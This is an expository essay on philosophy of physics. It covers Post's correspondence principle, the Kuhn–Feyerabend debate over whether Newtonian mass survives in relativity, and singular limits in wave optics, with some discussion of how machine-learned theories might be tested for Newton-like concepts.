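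This refutes the claim that successors preserve whole theories, but Post claimed less. Laudan himself listed seven things that philosophers have wanted successors to keep, and he wrote that Post asked only for the confirmed portions. Hilary Putnam and others had also asked for the laws and mechanisms. The density of the ether was never in $S^*$, because nobody had ever measured it.

Another of Laudan's examples is the belief that the laws of physics are the same for any process and its mirror image. Experiments in the 1950s showed that the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, breaks this rule. Roughly as Post would have predicted, the rule still holds for electromagnetism, which supplied most of the earlier evidence for it.

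Laudan also used the philosopher David Miller's logical result that if two theories disagree, each has true consequences that the other lacks. In a contrived example, the statement "Either a body's momentum is exactly $mv$ at nine tenths of the speed of light, or a gold atom has 79 protons" is true because its second half is true. It follows from Newtonian mechanics, which implies the first half, but not from relativity, which contradicts the first half and implies nothing about gold. Physicists would not mind losing this consequence, but Miller's result still rules out the simplest version of the idea that science accumulates truths, on which a successor keeps every true consequence of its predecessor.

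Laudan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had criticised the wave theory of light for failing to keep the mechanisms of the particle theory. He thought scientists accept a theory if it works, regardless of what it keeps from earlier theories. He also warned that a rule requiring new theories to preserve the entities of current ones would freeze science in its present state. A physicist following such a rule in 1905 would have had to reject relativity because it left out the ether.

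### Saunders on epicycles and the ether

Saunders conceded that one can always find some theorem or explanation in an old theory that has no exact counterpart in its successor. He thought the task was to decide which losses matter. He defended Post by considering only mechanics, field theory and closely related subjects, and only theories with a systematic mathematical form and strong support from measurements. This excludes most of Laudan's examples from physics. Descartes's whirlpools, for instance, were never a mathematical theory of that kind. Saunders discussed the cases of Copernicus and the ether in detail.

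Ptolemy described the path of a planet by putting circles on circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. If points in the plane of the motion are complex numbers, the planet's position at time $t$ is

$$z(t) = c_1e^{i\omega_1t} + c_2e^{i\omega_2t}$$

Here $|c_1|$ and $|c_2|$ are the radii of the deferent and the epicycle, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the rates at which they turn. Each further epicycle adds another term of the same form. This is an early version of a Fourier series, which builds a repeating motion from simple oscillations. Physicists now use Fourier series widely.

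Copernicus moved the centre from the Earth to the Sun but still described the planets' motions with circles on circles. The same mathematics works with either centre because a planet's position as seen from the Earth is its position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's position relative to the Sun. If each of those is a sum of circular motions, so is the difference. Saunders therefore thinks the central mathematical idea of ancient astronomy survived.

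The argument is weaker than it looks, because a Fourier series with enough terms can fit almost any repeating path, even a square one. The form is so flexible that nearly any new theory in astronomy could have kept it.

The equant is a better test of Post's view. Ptolemy let the deferent turn at an uneven rate that would look steady from the equant, a point away from the deferent's centre. According to the historian Saunders follows, Copernicus considered removing the equant his greatest achievement. But it had worked well, and Newtonian mechanics explains why, even though it contains no equant. A planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and from the other, empty focus it appears to move at an almost steady rate. For Mars, the departure from steady motion is never more than about an eighth of a degree.

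In discussing the ether, Saunders separates the mathematics of continuous materials from its application to empty space. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had treated the ether as an insulating material that responds to electric fields, much as glass does, and physicists can still apply nearly all of that work to real materials. They gave up the idea that empty space contains such a material. That idea implied a special state of rest, which experiments repeatedly failed to detect. Saunders allows that dropping the ether would have looked like a Kuhn loss if someone had explained Maxwell's equations by the mechanics of the ether, but nobody had. He concludes, "Post, I suggest, was right, and Kuhn was wrong."

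### Equations that outlive their interpretation

Laudan had counted the ether theories of light as successful, and they did make excellent predictions. In 1989, John Worrall argued that they succeeded because their equations were right, even though they were wrong about the nature of light. This position is called structural realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall wanted to do justice to two arguments. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. The other is that scientists have abandoned many successful theories and will probably abandon today's as well.

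Worrall's main example was Augustin Fresnel, who worked out in the early 19th century how much light a transparent surface reflects. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether. When the vibration is at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, his formula for the reflected amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

$$r = -\frac{\sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}{\sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2)}$$

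where $\theta_1$ is the angle of the incoming ray and $\theta_2$ that of the ray inside the material, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field gives the same formula, but the amplitude is now the strength of an electric field. For light that strikes ordinary glass head-on, both theories predict that about 4 per cent of it comes back.

In Post's notation, $T$ replaces the vibration of the ether with the electric field, and $Q$ restricts Maxwell's theory to transparent, non-magnetic materials. The old formula then follows exactly, with no need for any quantity to become small. This makes Fresnel's theory an unusually favourable case for structural realism, since Newton's formulas hold only as approximations.

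*Continuity and discontinuity in theory change* gives a different account of why old equations survive. It accepts that new theories must reproduce the successes of old ones, but treats the surviving regularities as emergent, meaning that they hold approximately, in a limited part of the new theory's domain, and that one would not expect them from its fundamental laws. On this account, an equation's survival is not evidence that it captured something fundamental.

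Saunders, who defends a form of structural realism, counts the surviving parts of a theory as significant and others, such as the ether, as insignificant. Hartmann objects that if survival is what makes a part significant, Saunders's thesis that significant parts survive can never turn out false. Hartmann calls this an "immunization strategy", a term from the philosopher Hans Albert.

The charge is somewhat persuasive against Saunders but less so against Post, because physicists can judge which of a theory's results have been tested successfully without waiting for its successor. In 1850, a physicist could have listed Fresnel's reflection formula as tested and the density of the ether as untested, and would not have had to revise the list after Maxwell.

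### Seven kinds of correspondence

Hartmann doubts that any single principle covers the whole history of physics. He drew on the essays in the volume for Post to list seven relations that can hold between a theory and its successor.

| Kind | What carries over | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term | A word | "Mass" in Newtonian mechanics and relativity |
| Numerical | The values of some quantities | The colours of light that hydrogen gives off, in Bohr's early atomic theory and in quantum mechanics |
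| Observational | What an observer should expect to see | A ball bouncing between two walls, in classical mechanics and in David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics |
| Boundary condition | A result of one theory, which becomes a starting condition in another | Successive theories of the origin of life |
| Law | An equation, often approximately | $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ for kinetic energy |
| Model | A simplified system | A weight on a spring, in classical and quantum mechanics |
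| Structure | Mathematical form | The symmetries of space and time in Newtonian mechanics and relativity |

Some of these relations are weak, as the example of the ball between two walls shows. In Bohm's theory, the ball need not be bouncing when nobody is observing it. The theory agrees with classical mechanics only about what an observer will find under well-defined conditions. Einstein rejected Bohm's theory for this reason.

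Matching numbers can be just as weak a link between theories. Bohr's early theory and quantum mechanics predict the same colours of light from hydrogen but start from very different assumptions. Hartmann thinks Post had law correspondence in mind, which implies that the numbers match too, although it need not cover every law of the new theory ($E = m_0c^2$ has no Newtonian counterpart). Structure correspondence does not imply matching numbers, because mathematical form may have little connection to anything measurable. But scientists can use a shared structure or model while they are still building a theory, whereas they can check numerical agreement only afterwards.

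Hartmann also found a case where it was unclear which older theory the principle applied to. BCS theory, published in 1957, explains conventional superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance only when they are extremely cold. In 1986, physicists discovered ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Some theorists tried to stay close to BCS, hoping to cover both types of material with one theory. Others proposed models that do not turn into BCS in any limit.

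If a single theory should cover both conventional superconductors and the ceramics, it should contain BCS as a limiting case, and Post's principle counts against the more radical models. If the ceramics need their own theory, BCS is not its predecessor and the principle does not apply. Theorists could find out which is true only by doing the research that the principle was supposed to guide. Hartmann (2007), in *Modeling High-Temperature Superconductivity*, concluded that such a principle is at best one tool among others.

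### Shaffer's reformulation

The principle is also hard to state precisely. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, starts from a traditional version:

$$(T_{i+1} \land p_j = c) \to T_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the predecessor and $T_{i+1}$ is the successor. The formula means that the successor, together with the assumption that some quantity $p_j$ has a special value $c$, logically implies the predecessor. Shaffer objects that a logical implication holds at all times, whichever theory came first, and contains no "ought", so it can't serve as advice on how to develop a theory.

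The implication can also fail because it leaves out other causes. If Newton's theory is true, Galileo's law should hold very nearly for a feather falling from a small height, but air resistance slows the feather so much that the law is badly wrong.

Shaffer's replacement is

$$O\big(\mathrm{REV}\langle T_{i+1},\, p_j = c\rangle = T_i\big)$$

where $O$ means "it ought to be the case that" and $\mathrm{REV}$ means revising a theory to include a new assumption while changing as little else as possible. Scientists should build the successor by making the smallest change to the predecessor that removes its conflict with the data. Putting the old assumption back should then return them to the predecessor. Shaffer admits that this is only a small step forward, since logicians have no agreed definition of the smallest revision.

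He then asks why anyone should follow the rule, and finds no good answer. One suggestion is that the rule is part of what we call science, but a convention gives no reason to expect better theories. Another is that scientists shouldn't throw away well-confirmed information because it is valuable. Shaffer replies that concepts change so much between theories that only uninterpreted equations survive, and evidence cannot confirm those.

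That last argument goes too far. Fresnel's formula reached Maxwell as more than a string of symbols. The angles of the rays and the brightness of the reflection meant the same to both men, and the same instruments could measure them. Hartmann's law correspondence includes a similar condition, that the terms keep the same meaning with respect to measurement.

### What the principle requires of any successor

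Post's condition concerns the finished theory, so it is the same whether a physicist, a symbolic regression program or a neural network produced it. Part of it follows from logic as soon as the new theory fits the old data. Suppose that Newton's predictions for Mars match the observed positions to within one arcminute. If a new theory's predictions also match them to within one arcminute, the two sets of predictions can't be more than two arcminutes apart. In general,

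$$|N - O| \le |N - D| + |D - O|$$

where $O$ is the old theory's prediction, $N$ is the new theory's and $D$ is the observed value.

This guarantee needs no evidence from history, but it covers only cases that someone has observed. Even a list of past positions would satisfy it. It does not imply that the two theories agree about untested cases or share an equation, or that one turns into the other as some quantity gets smaller. Logic and the data together guarantee what Hartmann calls numerical correspondence where there have been tests. The case for expecting a shared law or structure rests on the historical record.

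Scientists also aren't logically required to reject a theory that fails somewhere its predecessor succeeded. Laudan argues that a new theory with more confirmed consequences than the old one is better, even if it cannot explain why the old one worked. Scientists might then use the new theory for most purposes and keep the old one for the cases where it does better. Under Post's filter, they would have to reject the new theory, which seems a mistake if the gains are large and the loss is small.

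How far the track record applies to new kinds of discoverer depends on why new theories have kept what worked in old ones. Hartmann considers several explanations for this continuity. Realists hold that successive theories get closer to the truth. If that is the reason, the theories of a machine studying the same world should show the same continuity. Other explanations are social: young scientists learn the existing theories, may damage their careers by straying too far from them, and would publish very little if they started every problem from scratch. If those pressures produced the continuity, it would be weak evidence about a program that had learned only from data.

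Hartmann prefers an explanation based on coherence, meaning how well a set of beliefs fits together. He suggests that a new theory with links to a successful old one makes the whole set more coherent, though he had not yet worked this out in his mathematical model of coherence. If he is right, we would expect a machine's theory to be continuous with earlier ones only if the machine's makers, or the scientists who decide whether to accept the theory, want it to fit with the rest of science.

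## Kuhn and Feyerabend's view that the recovered equations are not Newton's

Post's scheme for recovering an old theory includes a translation, which for Newton and relativity means reading rest mass as Newton's mass. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that no such translation is correct. They accepted the algebra that turns relativistic formulas into Newtonian-looking ones at low speed, but denied that the resulting equations are Newton's, because their symbols stand for different things. They called such theories incommensurable, meaning that the theories don't share the meanings needed to state one in terms of the other.

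### Kuhn's argument

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) responded to a defence of Newton that most scientists and philosophers then accepted. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics very successfully, and relativity implies that its predictions are good at low speeds. According to the defence, a theory can't conflict with one of its own special cases, so Einstein refuted only those Newtonians who had claimed perfect accuracy at all speeds, a claim they never had evidence for.

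Kuhn replied that the same defence would rescue any theory that has ever worked. Phlogiston theory, for example, explained why some materials burn (they are rich in phlogiston) and why the air in a closed vessel shrinks when something burns in it (the released phlogiston reduces the air's elasticity). If its supporters had applied it only to the cases it handled well, nobody could have refuted it.

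He also thought the defence would bring research to a halt. If a theory covers only the observations already made, and only to the precision already reached, scientists have no grounds for relying on it anywhere new. Urbain Le Verrier had to rely on Newton's theory beyond existing observations in 1846 to work out where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit likewise became a puzzle only because astronomers expected Newton's law to hold there to within a few arcseconds.

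The phlogiston comparison may be less damaging than Kuhn intended. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) presents a theorem about two theories that succeed in the same domain. Under certain conditions, the older theory contains theoretical expressions that were responsible for its success and correspond to expressions in the newer one. The paper applies the theorem to both phlogiston and mass, so on this view the phlogiston theory was also partly right.

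Kuhn's main argument concerns the derivation itself, and it has five steps:

1. Write the laws of relativity as statements $E_1, E_2, \dots, E_n$ about position, time, rest mass and so on.
2. Add a statement that restricts them to slow bodies, such as $(v/c)^2 \ll 1$.
3. Derive new statements $N_1, N_2, \dots, N_m$, which have the same form as Newton's laws.
4. Ask what the symbols in the new statements stand for. Nothing in the derivation changed them, so they still stand for relativistic position, time and mass.
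5. Newton's laws are about Newtonian position, time and mass, so the new statements are not Newton's laws.

One could give the symbols Newton's meanings at the end, but Kuhn would not count that as deriving Newton's laws. Reassigning the meanings also takes hindsight, because nobody before Einstein could have known which concepts needed reinterpreting.

Kuhn granted that the calculation explains why Newton's laws seemed to work and justifies drivers in acting as though they lived in a Newtonian universe. A similar argument justifies surveyors in treating the Earth as the centre of the heavens, even though it is not. But he held that the calculation does not make Newton's theory a limiting case of Einstein's.

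The argument depends mostly on step 4, and in particular on the claim that mass in relativity is a different thing from Newton's mass. Kuhn supported this claim in a short aside, saying that Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy. He returned to the meanings of scientific words in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, where he wrote that historians keep finding passages in old scientific texts that make no sense. He thought this happens because the words in them were once used differently. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, along with the laws that connect them, so a change in the laws affects the meanings of all three.

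### Feyerabend's argument

Ernest Nagel's account of reduction requires the old theory's laws to follow logically from the new theory, and the old theory's terms to keep their meanings. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend argued that neither condition holds for the major theories of physics.

Feyerabend argued against the logical requirement with Nagel's own example, Galileo's law. Newton's theory contradicts that law, but by an amount too small for Galileo's experiments to detect. Defenders of Nagel said that everyone knows explanation can be approximate. Feyerabend called this a "curious remark", since strict deduction had been the core of the theory they were defending.

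His simplest example of a change in meaning is the word "down". People once argued that the Earth could not be round because anyone on the far side would fall off. They used "down" to mean a single direction throughout space. Someone who thinks that things fall towards the Earth's centre cannot use the word that way, although both sides would agree about which way a stone falls in Athens.

Temperature is a harder case. Classical thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that an ideal reversible engine takes in at one and gives out at the other:

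$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

Feyerabend says that if the ratio is the same whatever the engine is made of, this definition implies that heat never flows from cold to hot by itself. In the molecular theory of heat, tiny amounts occasionally do flow that way by chance, so no quantity in that theory behaves exactly as the old temperature was supposed to.

Feyerabend made the same argument about mass. He said that mass in relativity is a relation between a body and a frame of reference (the point of view of an observer in some state of motion), whereas in classical physics it is a property of the body alone. Measurements of classical and relativistic mass give the same values for slow bodies, but he thought they were measurements of different things. He added that defining the classical concept exactly in relativistic terms would require assuming that light travels infinitely fast.

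Gutschmidt (2014), in *Reduction and the Neighbourhood of Theories*, accepts that strict deduction is impossible but holds that the theories can still be compared. When using general relativity to describe a planet's orbit, physicists usually treat the planet as a test particle with no gravity of its own, following a path through curved spacetime. Newton's theory describes a force between two masses. These concepts differ, but mathematicians can still show that the solutions of the two theories' equations lie close together. Gutschmidt calls such theories neighbours.

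The logical half of Feyerabend's argument defeats Nagel's account as Nagel first stated it. But physicists who recover Newton from Einstein are not attempting the strict deduction that account requires, and Post had already allowed for approximate agreement between theories that contradict each other. Whether the concepts carry over is a harder question, and most of the debate about it has concerned mass.

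### Two quantities called mass

Physicists have used the word "mass" for two quantities in relativity. Rest mass, $m$, is the mass that an observer moving with the body would measure. Relativistic mass, $\gamma m$, is the body's momentum divided by its velocity, and also its total energy divided by $c^2$. The two are nearly equal for slow bodies, but at nine tenths of the speed of light the relativistic mass is 2.3 times the rest mass.

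Newton's mass has all of the properties in this table, but neither relativistic quantity does.

| Property of Newton's mass | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All observers agree on its value | Yes | No |
| Momentum equals mass times velocity | No | Yes |
| The total is the same before and after every collision | No | Yes |

Two lumps of clay illustrate the last row. Each has a rest mass of 1 kilogram, and they collide head-on, each moving at $0.6c$, and stick together. In Newton's theory, their total mass is 2 kilograms before and after the collision. In relativity, $\gamma$ is 1.25 at that speed, so their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kilograms. The collision leaves a hot lump at rest, whose mass is also 2.5 kilograms. The total relativistic mass has stayed the same, but the total rest mass has risen from 2 kilograms to 2.5 because the energy of motion has become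 heat inside the lump.

### Which one did Newton mean?

In 1973, the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newton's word "mass" referred to. In a passage that Rivadulla quotes, Field says the word "partially denoted" each and fully denoted neither.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field later compared this with the phrase "heavier than" as used before Newton, when people did not distinguish mass from weight (the pull of gravity on a body). On the Earth's surface, weight is nearly proportional to mass, so the difference hardly mattered. But a 2-kilogram stone on the Moon has more mass than a 1-kilogram stone on the Earth and weighs only about a third as much. Field thinks there is no answer to whether the stone on the Moon is "heavier" in the old sense.

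By the same reasoning, there is no answer to whether a 1-kilogram body moving at $0.9c$ is "more massive" in Newton's sense than a 2-kilogram body at rest, because the moving body has less rest mass but more relativistic mass. The Sun is more massive than the Earth on either reading, so a Newtonian who said so was right. Nearly everything else that Newtonians successfully said about mass is also true on both readings, which makes Field's view milder than it first sounds. He also pointed out that future physicists may find distinctions that present-day words blur.

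John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that there is strong evidence that Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass. One argument for their view is that the second row of the table depends on how one defines velocity. Relativity also has a four-dimensional velocity, which combines motion through space with the passage of time. Multiplying it by the rest mass gives the body's energy and momentum together, so a version of Newton's formula for momentum holds for rest mass. The third row still counts against their view. Rest mass seems to deserve the name "mass" more than relativistic mass does, but how much more depends on which properties of Newton's mass one considers essential.

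Other philosophers tried to avoid arguments about meaning by concentrating on what words refer to. Friedman took this approach to the word "simultaneous" in Newtonian mechanics and relativity. The best-known theory of this kind is the causal theory of reference, which Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed. On this theory, a word's reference depends on the things people were dealing with when they used it, so it can stay the same even if their beliefs about those things change completely. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before modern chemistry, people there would have had the same beliefs about their liquid as people on Earth had about water, but the two groups would have been talking about different substances. Conversely, J. J. Thomson, Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac described the electron in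 very different ways, but on the causal theory they were all talking about whatever caused the results of their experiments.

Simon Saunders argues in *To What Physics Corresponds* that this doesn't help with mass. Nothing in the Newtonian description of mass determines whether the word refers to rest mass or relativistic mass. If it refers to whatever caused the result of an experiment, it can refer to different quantities in different experiments. A scale weighing a box of hot gas responds to the energy of the moving molecules, and so to the sum of their relativistic masses. Counting the molecules and multiplying by the rest mass of each would give a slightly smaller number. Working out which quantity an experiment involves also requires relativity, which Newton did not have. Saunders concludes that reference is a "red herring" and thinks it is enough for relativity to explain why Newtonian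 mechanics succeeded.

Norton's *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (2017) suggests why this dispute has lasted so long. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5, the bag must hold ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Similarly, a theory can contain errors and still refer to the right thing if the things that scientific words could refer to are well separated, like whole numbers. If those things are packed together like points on a line, any change in the theory's description picks out something new. Norton suggests that realists, who think science describes a world independent of our theories, tend to assume that the possible referents are well separated, while antirealists tend to assume that they are packed together. Kuhn fits this pattern, since he doubted that anyone could say what is "really there" without relying on some theory.

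Norton himself thinks that Newton's theory and Einstein's refer to the same property of the Moon, because no other property is close enough to be what "mass" refers to. Field's problem is that there are two close candidates, the Moon's rest mass and its relativistic mass, which are different quantities even though they differ by only about 6 parts in a trillion as measured from the Earth.

### Replies that mass did not change

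Rivadulla rejects the idea that mass in relativity depends on motion. A body's energy $E$ and momentum $p$ differ from one observer to another, but the combination

$$m^2c^2 = \frac{E^2}{c^2} - p^2$$

is the same for all of them. At $0.6c$, for instance, the energy is $1.25mc^2$ and the momentum is $0.75mc$. Since $1.25^2 - 0.75^2 = 1$, the formula gives back $m^2c^2$, just as it does for a body at rest. Rivadulla concludes that mass is an intrinsic property in both theories, like electric charge, and that physicists should drop the term "relativistic mass". On this view, Einstein was talking about the same quantity as Newton and discovered new facts about it.

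Experiments do not require the concept of relativistic mass. Magnets bend a beam of fast electrons less than Newtonian mechanics predicts, and physicists once described this as the electrons getting heavier. The historian Max Jammer conceded that one can write the equation for the beam's curvature without mentioning a variable mass. Einstein wrote in a 1948 letter that relativistic mass has no clear definition and that it is better to use only rest mass. Petkov points out in *On Relativistic Mass* that a widely quoted English translation of the letter contains phrases that are not in the German.

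Rivadulla has a good answer to Feyerabend, who said that mass in relativity is relative to a frame of reference. The answer is weaker against Kuhn, who objected that mass can turn into energy in Einstein's theory but is conserved in Newton's. Every observer agrees on the rest mass of each lump of clay, but the total rest mass still changes when the lumps collide.

Delhôtel (2018), in *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, argues that debating mass can never settle whether the two theories are incommensurable. He agrees with Rivadulla that relativistic mass comes from an unnecessary reading of the formulas, which removes one argument for incommensurability. But he also thinks that the existence of an invariant rest mass does not justify identifying it with Newton's mass, even in a limit, so followers of Kuhn and Feyerabend can keep their position. He looks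 instead at how the two theories arise, and shows that their rules for relating observers in relative motion follow from the same set of assumptions. Theories that share such a source are logically connected, even if one is not simply a limiting case of the other.

### The place of energy, momentum and mass in each theory

In *To What Physics Corresponds*, Saunders also looks beyond mass and compares the role each quantity plays in the symmetry groups of the two theories. A symmetry group here is the set of changes one can make to a whole physical system without changing the laws it obeys. Newtonian mechanics and special relativity allow the same kinds of change: shifts in time, shifts in space, rotations, and boosts, which set the whole system moving at a steady velocity.

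Energy and momentum have the same roles in both groups, although the formula for energy is different in relativity. Anyone who knows how a system's energy depends on the positions and momenta of its parts can calculate how the system will change over time. Physicists therefore say that energy generates shifts in time. Momentum generates shifts in space in the same sense.

What differs between the groups is how the changes combine. In Newtonian mechanics, a boost of $u$ followed by a boost of $v$ in the same direction gives a speed of $u + v$. In relativity it gives

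$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv/c^2}$$

In relativity, two boosts of half the speed of light in the same direction combine to give $0.8c$, not $c$. Two boosts of 30 km/s fall short of 60 km/s by only 0.6 millimetres per second. As speeds become small compared with $c$, the relativistic rules for combining boosts approach the Newtonian ones. Mathematicians call this limit a group contraction.

Mass behaves differently from energy and momentum. Suppose that one shifts a system by a distance $a$ and then boosts it to a low speed $v$, or does these in the opposite order. In relativity, the main difference between the results is a shift in time of $va/c^2$, which is the simultaneity term from the Lorentz transformation. Energy generates shifts in time, so the size of the mismatch is the energy multiplied by this shift:

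$$E \times \frac{va}{c^2}$$

As $c$ grows, the shift in time approaches zero. But a slow body's energy is nearly all rest energy, $mc^2$, which grows as fast as the shift shrinks, so the product of the energy and the shift approaches $mva$. In the Newtonian group, this product no longer corresponds to any shift in space or time, and the $m$ in it is Newton's mass.

Newton's mass is therefore an element of the Newtonian group, separate from the elements that generate shifts, rotations and boosts. Rest mass is not a separate element of the relativistic group, because it is a function of energy and momentum. Relativistic mass, $E/c^2$, takes the place of Newton's mass in the mismatch. Rest mass and relativistic mass therefore each resemble Newton's mass in part, and Saunders traces Field's puzzle to the fact that Newton's mass generates none of the shifts, rotations or boosts.

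This is a better answer to Kuhn than an argument about what Newton's words meant, because it specifies which relations between quantities survive and which do not. But it also partly supports Kuhn's view, because physicists worked out the four-dimensional geometry of Newtonian mechanics only after Einstein and Hermann Minkowski had done the same for relativity. Saunders thinks they were finding structure that Newton's theory had always contained. Kuhn would probably have called it a reinterpretation that needed hindsight. Saunders also admits that the match is incomplete, since it leaves out gravity and how experimenters apply these concepts in the laboratory.

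### What would count as having Newton's concept

A network that learns from positions and times does not use the word "mass", so whether Newton was referring to rest mass makes no difference to it. Feyerabend discussed instrumentalism, the view that a theory is a device for making predictions and does not state anything, so a new theory cannot contradict an old one. He rejected instrumentalism for human theories, but it almost literally describes a model that only predicts. The argument about meaning applies to such a model only if something inside it works like a concept.

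An AI could reproduce every numerical prediction of Newton's theory without having Newton's concepts. General relativity predicts the orbits of the planets without a gravitational force. Feyerabend expected that theorists from different traditions, with different mathematical tools, would arrive at theories that fit all the known facts but contradict one another. A network with no scientific education would be an extreme case of such a theorist. His argument shows that contradictory theories can fit the same data, but not that a machine's theory would contradict ours.

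If Kuhn is right, a machine that outdid human physicists would almost have to lack Newton's exact concept of mass, because nothing in nature has all the properties he gave it, including conservation in every collision. Einstein's theory lacks the concept for the same reason, so its absence would be poor evidence that a machine's theory was alien to human physics. Checking whether anything in the model plays the same role as mass would be more informative.

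In Newtonian mechanics, a single number for each body determines how it responds to a push, how it rebounds from a collision and how strongly it attracts other bodies. A model with a separate rule for each kind of experiment could match all the data without containing such a number. To distinguish the two kinds of model, researchers could train a model on all three kinds of experiment and then show it a new body only in collisions. A model that uses one quantity for mass should be able to predict how fast a small moon would orbit that body at a given distance, while a model with separate rules would have no basis for that prediction. Researchers could also change the internal numbers that seem to encode the body's mass and check whether all three kinds of prediction change as they would for a heavier body.

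For slow bodies this test can't distinguish Newton's mass from the two relativistic quantities, because all three have nearly the same value, but the clay collision can. Suppose a model has learned only from slow bodies, and researchers have it predict the mass of the lump that forms when two 1-kilogram lumps collide at $0.6c$. A prediction of 2 kilograms would suggest that the model extends its rule to new cases as Newton did, with the same error. Kuhn insisted that a theory commits scientists to claims about cases nobody has tested, and the experiment would reveal this kind of commitment. Other predictions would be harder to interpret, because a network can also extrapolate badly when it has learned no general rule.

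A language model can define all three kinds of mass because its training text describes them, so asking it for definitions would show little about which one it uses. Researchers could instead give it measurements from an invented world, with unfamiliar names for the quantities, and test whether it uses what it learns from collisions to predict orbits.

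## Cases where the limit fails or gives more than one answer

Kuhn and Feyerabend accepted the algebra of the low-speed limit, but for other pairs of theories the algebra itself is a problem. The physicist Michael Berry thinks most limits in physics are singular, meaning that behaviour very close to the limit differs in kind from behaviour at the limit.

Batterman illustrates this with a quadratic equation:

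$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

The equation $\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$ has solutions of about 0.99 and −101 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and about 0.9999 and −10,001 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. When $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, the equation becomes $x - 1 = 0$, which has only one solution. The other solution goes to negative infinity as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, so dropping the first term because it looks small loses that solution.

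Batterman counts relativity's low-speed limit as regular, but he denies that wave optics reduces to the older theory of light rays, or quantum mechanics to classical mechanics, because those limits are singular. This threatens Post's principle, because a successor cannot turn into its predecessor in a limit that doesn't exist. Post had blamed quantum mechanics, not his principle, for the mismatch. Batterman acknowledges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that his view is not the usual one among philosophers of science.

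### Two flashlights on a wall

If two equal flashlights shine on the same patch of wall, ray optics predicts that the patch is twice as bright as with one. Berry uses this example in *Singular Limits* (2002) to show how hard it is to derive $1 + 1 = 2$ from the wave theory.

In the wave theory, one adds the waves first and then squares the result to get the brightness. Suppose that each beam alone would give a brightness of 1, and that the waves arrive at some point with phases $\phi$ and $-\phi$ (the phase is the stage a wave has reached in its cycle). The brightness is then

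$$|e^{i\phi} + e^{-i\phi}|^2 = 4\cos^2\phi = 2 + 2\cos 2\phi$$

which can be anything from 0 to 4. If each beam arrives at a small angle $\theta$ to the perpendicular, then $\phi = 2\pi\theta x/\lambda$, where $x$ is the distance from the centre of the pattern and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The wall is covered in bright and dark stripes, a distance $\lambda/2\theta$ apart. For green light from flashlights 10 centimetres apart and a metre from the wall, the spacing is about 5 thousandths of a millimetre.

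Ray optics is supposed to be the limit of wave optics as the wavelength goes to zero, but this fails when two equal beams overlap and form bright and dark stripes. If each beam alone has a brightness of 1, ray optics gives a brightness of 2 throughout the overlap. In wave optics, a point one millimetre from the centre of the pattern is exactly 200 stripes out at a wavelength of 500 nanometres and has a brightness of 4. At 498.75 nanometres, the same point is 200.5 stripes out and completely dark. As the wavelength shrinks further, the point keeps switching between bright and dark, so its brightness has no limit. The brightness at the exact centre does have a limit, but it is 4, twice the ray optics value.

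The average over a small area does approach 2 as the wavelength shrinks to zero. For a detector of width $w$, the recorded brightness differs from 2 by at most $\lambda/(\pi\theta w)$, which is 1.6 per cent of the total when the detector is a tenth of a millimetre wide. Real flashlights blur the stripes even more because their light is a mixture of wavelengths and their waves are not in step.

Berry stresses that the averaging is an additional idea that one has to add to the wave formula. That is true, but it weakens Post's position only slightly. The well-confirmed part of ray optics covered measurements over areas much wider than a stripe. Nobody had tested its predictions for single points, so the wave theory does not have to reproduce them.

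### The rainbow

A ray of sunlight that enters a raindrop, reflects off the back and comes out changes direction by an amount that depends on where it entered. Many rays come out at nearly the same angle, about 42 degrees from the point opposite the Sun, and this is where we see the rainbow. A line or surface along which rays crowd together like this is called a caustic. Ray optics predicts the rainbow's position correctly, but it also predicts infinite brightness at the caustic and no light from these rays just beyond it.

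The wave theory removes the infinity. Batterman gives the height of the wave near the caustic as

$$\psi(C) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{i(s^3/3 + Cs)}\,ds$$

where $C$ measures the distance from the caustic and $s$ labels the paths that light could take. Rays are the paths for which the expression in brackets is momentarily steady, which requires $s^2 + C = 0$. On the bright side, where $C$ is negative, two rays reach each point and interfere. They merge at the caustic. Where $C$ is positive there are no rays, but a little light still gets there. The astronomer George Airy worked out the pattern in 1838. It peaks just inside the bright side, has 44 per cent of that peak brightness at the caustic itself, and then fades away quickly.

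Batterman argues that this explanation belongs to neither theory. The waves come from wave optics, but the expression $s^3/3 + Cs$ describes how a family of rays folds over on itself, and wave optics has no rays. He therefore counts "catastrophe optics" as a third theory, named after the mathematics that classifies such folds. It also explains why rainbows look so alike. The fold keeps its basic form when the wavefront changes shape slightly, so the pattern does not depend on the details of each drop.

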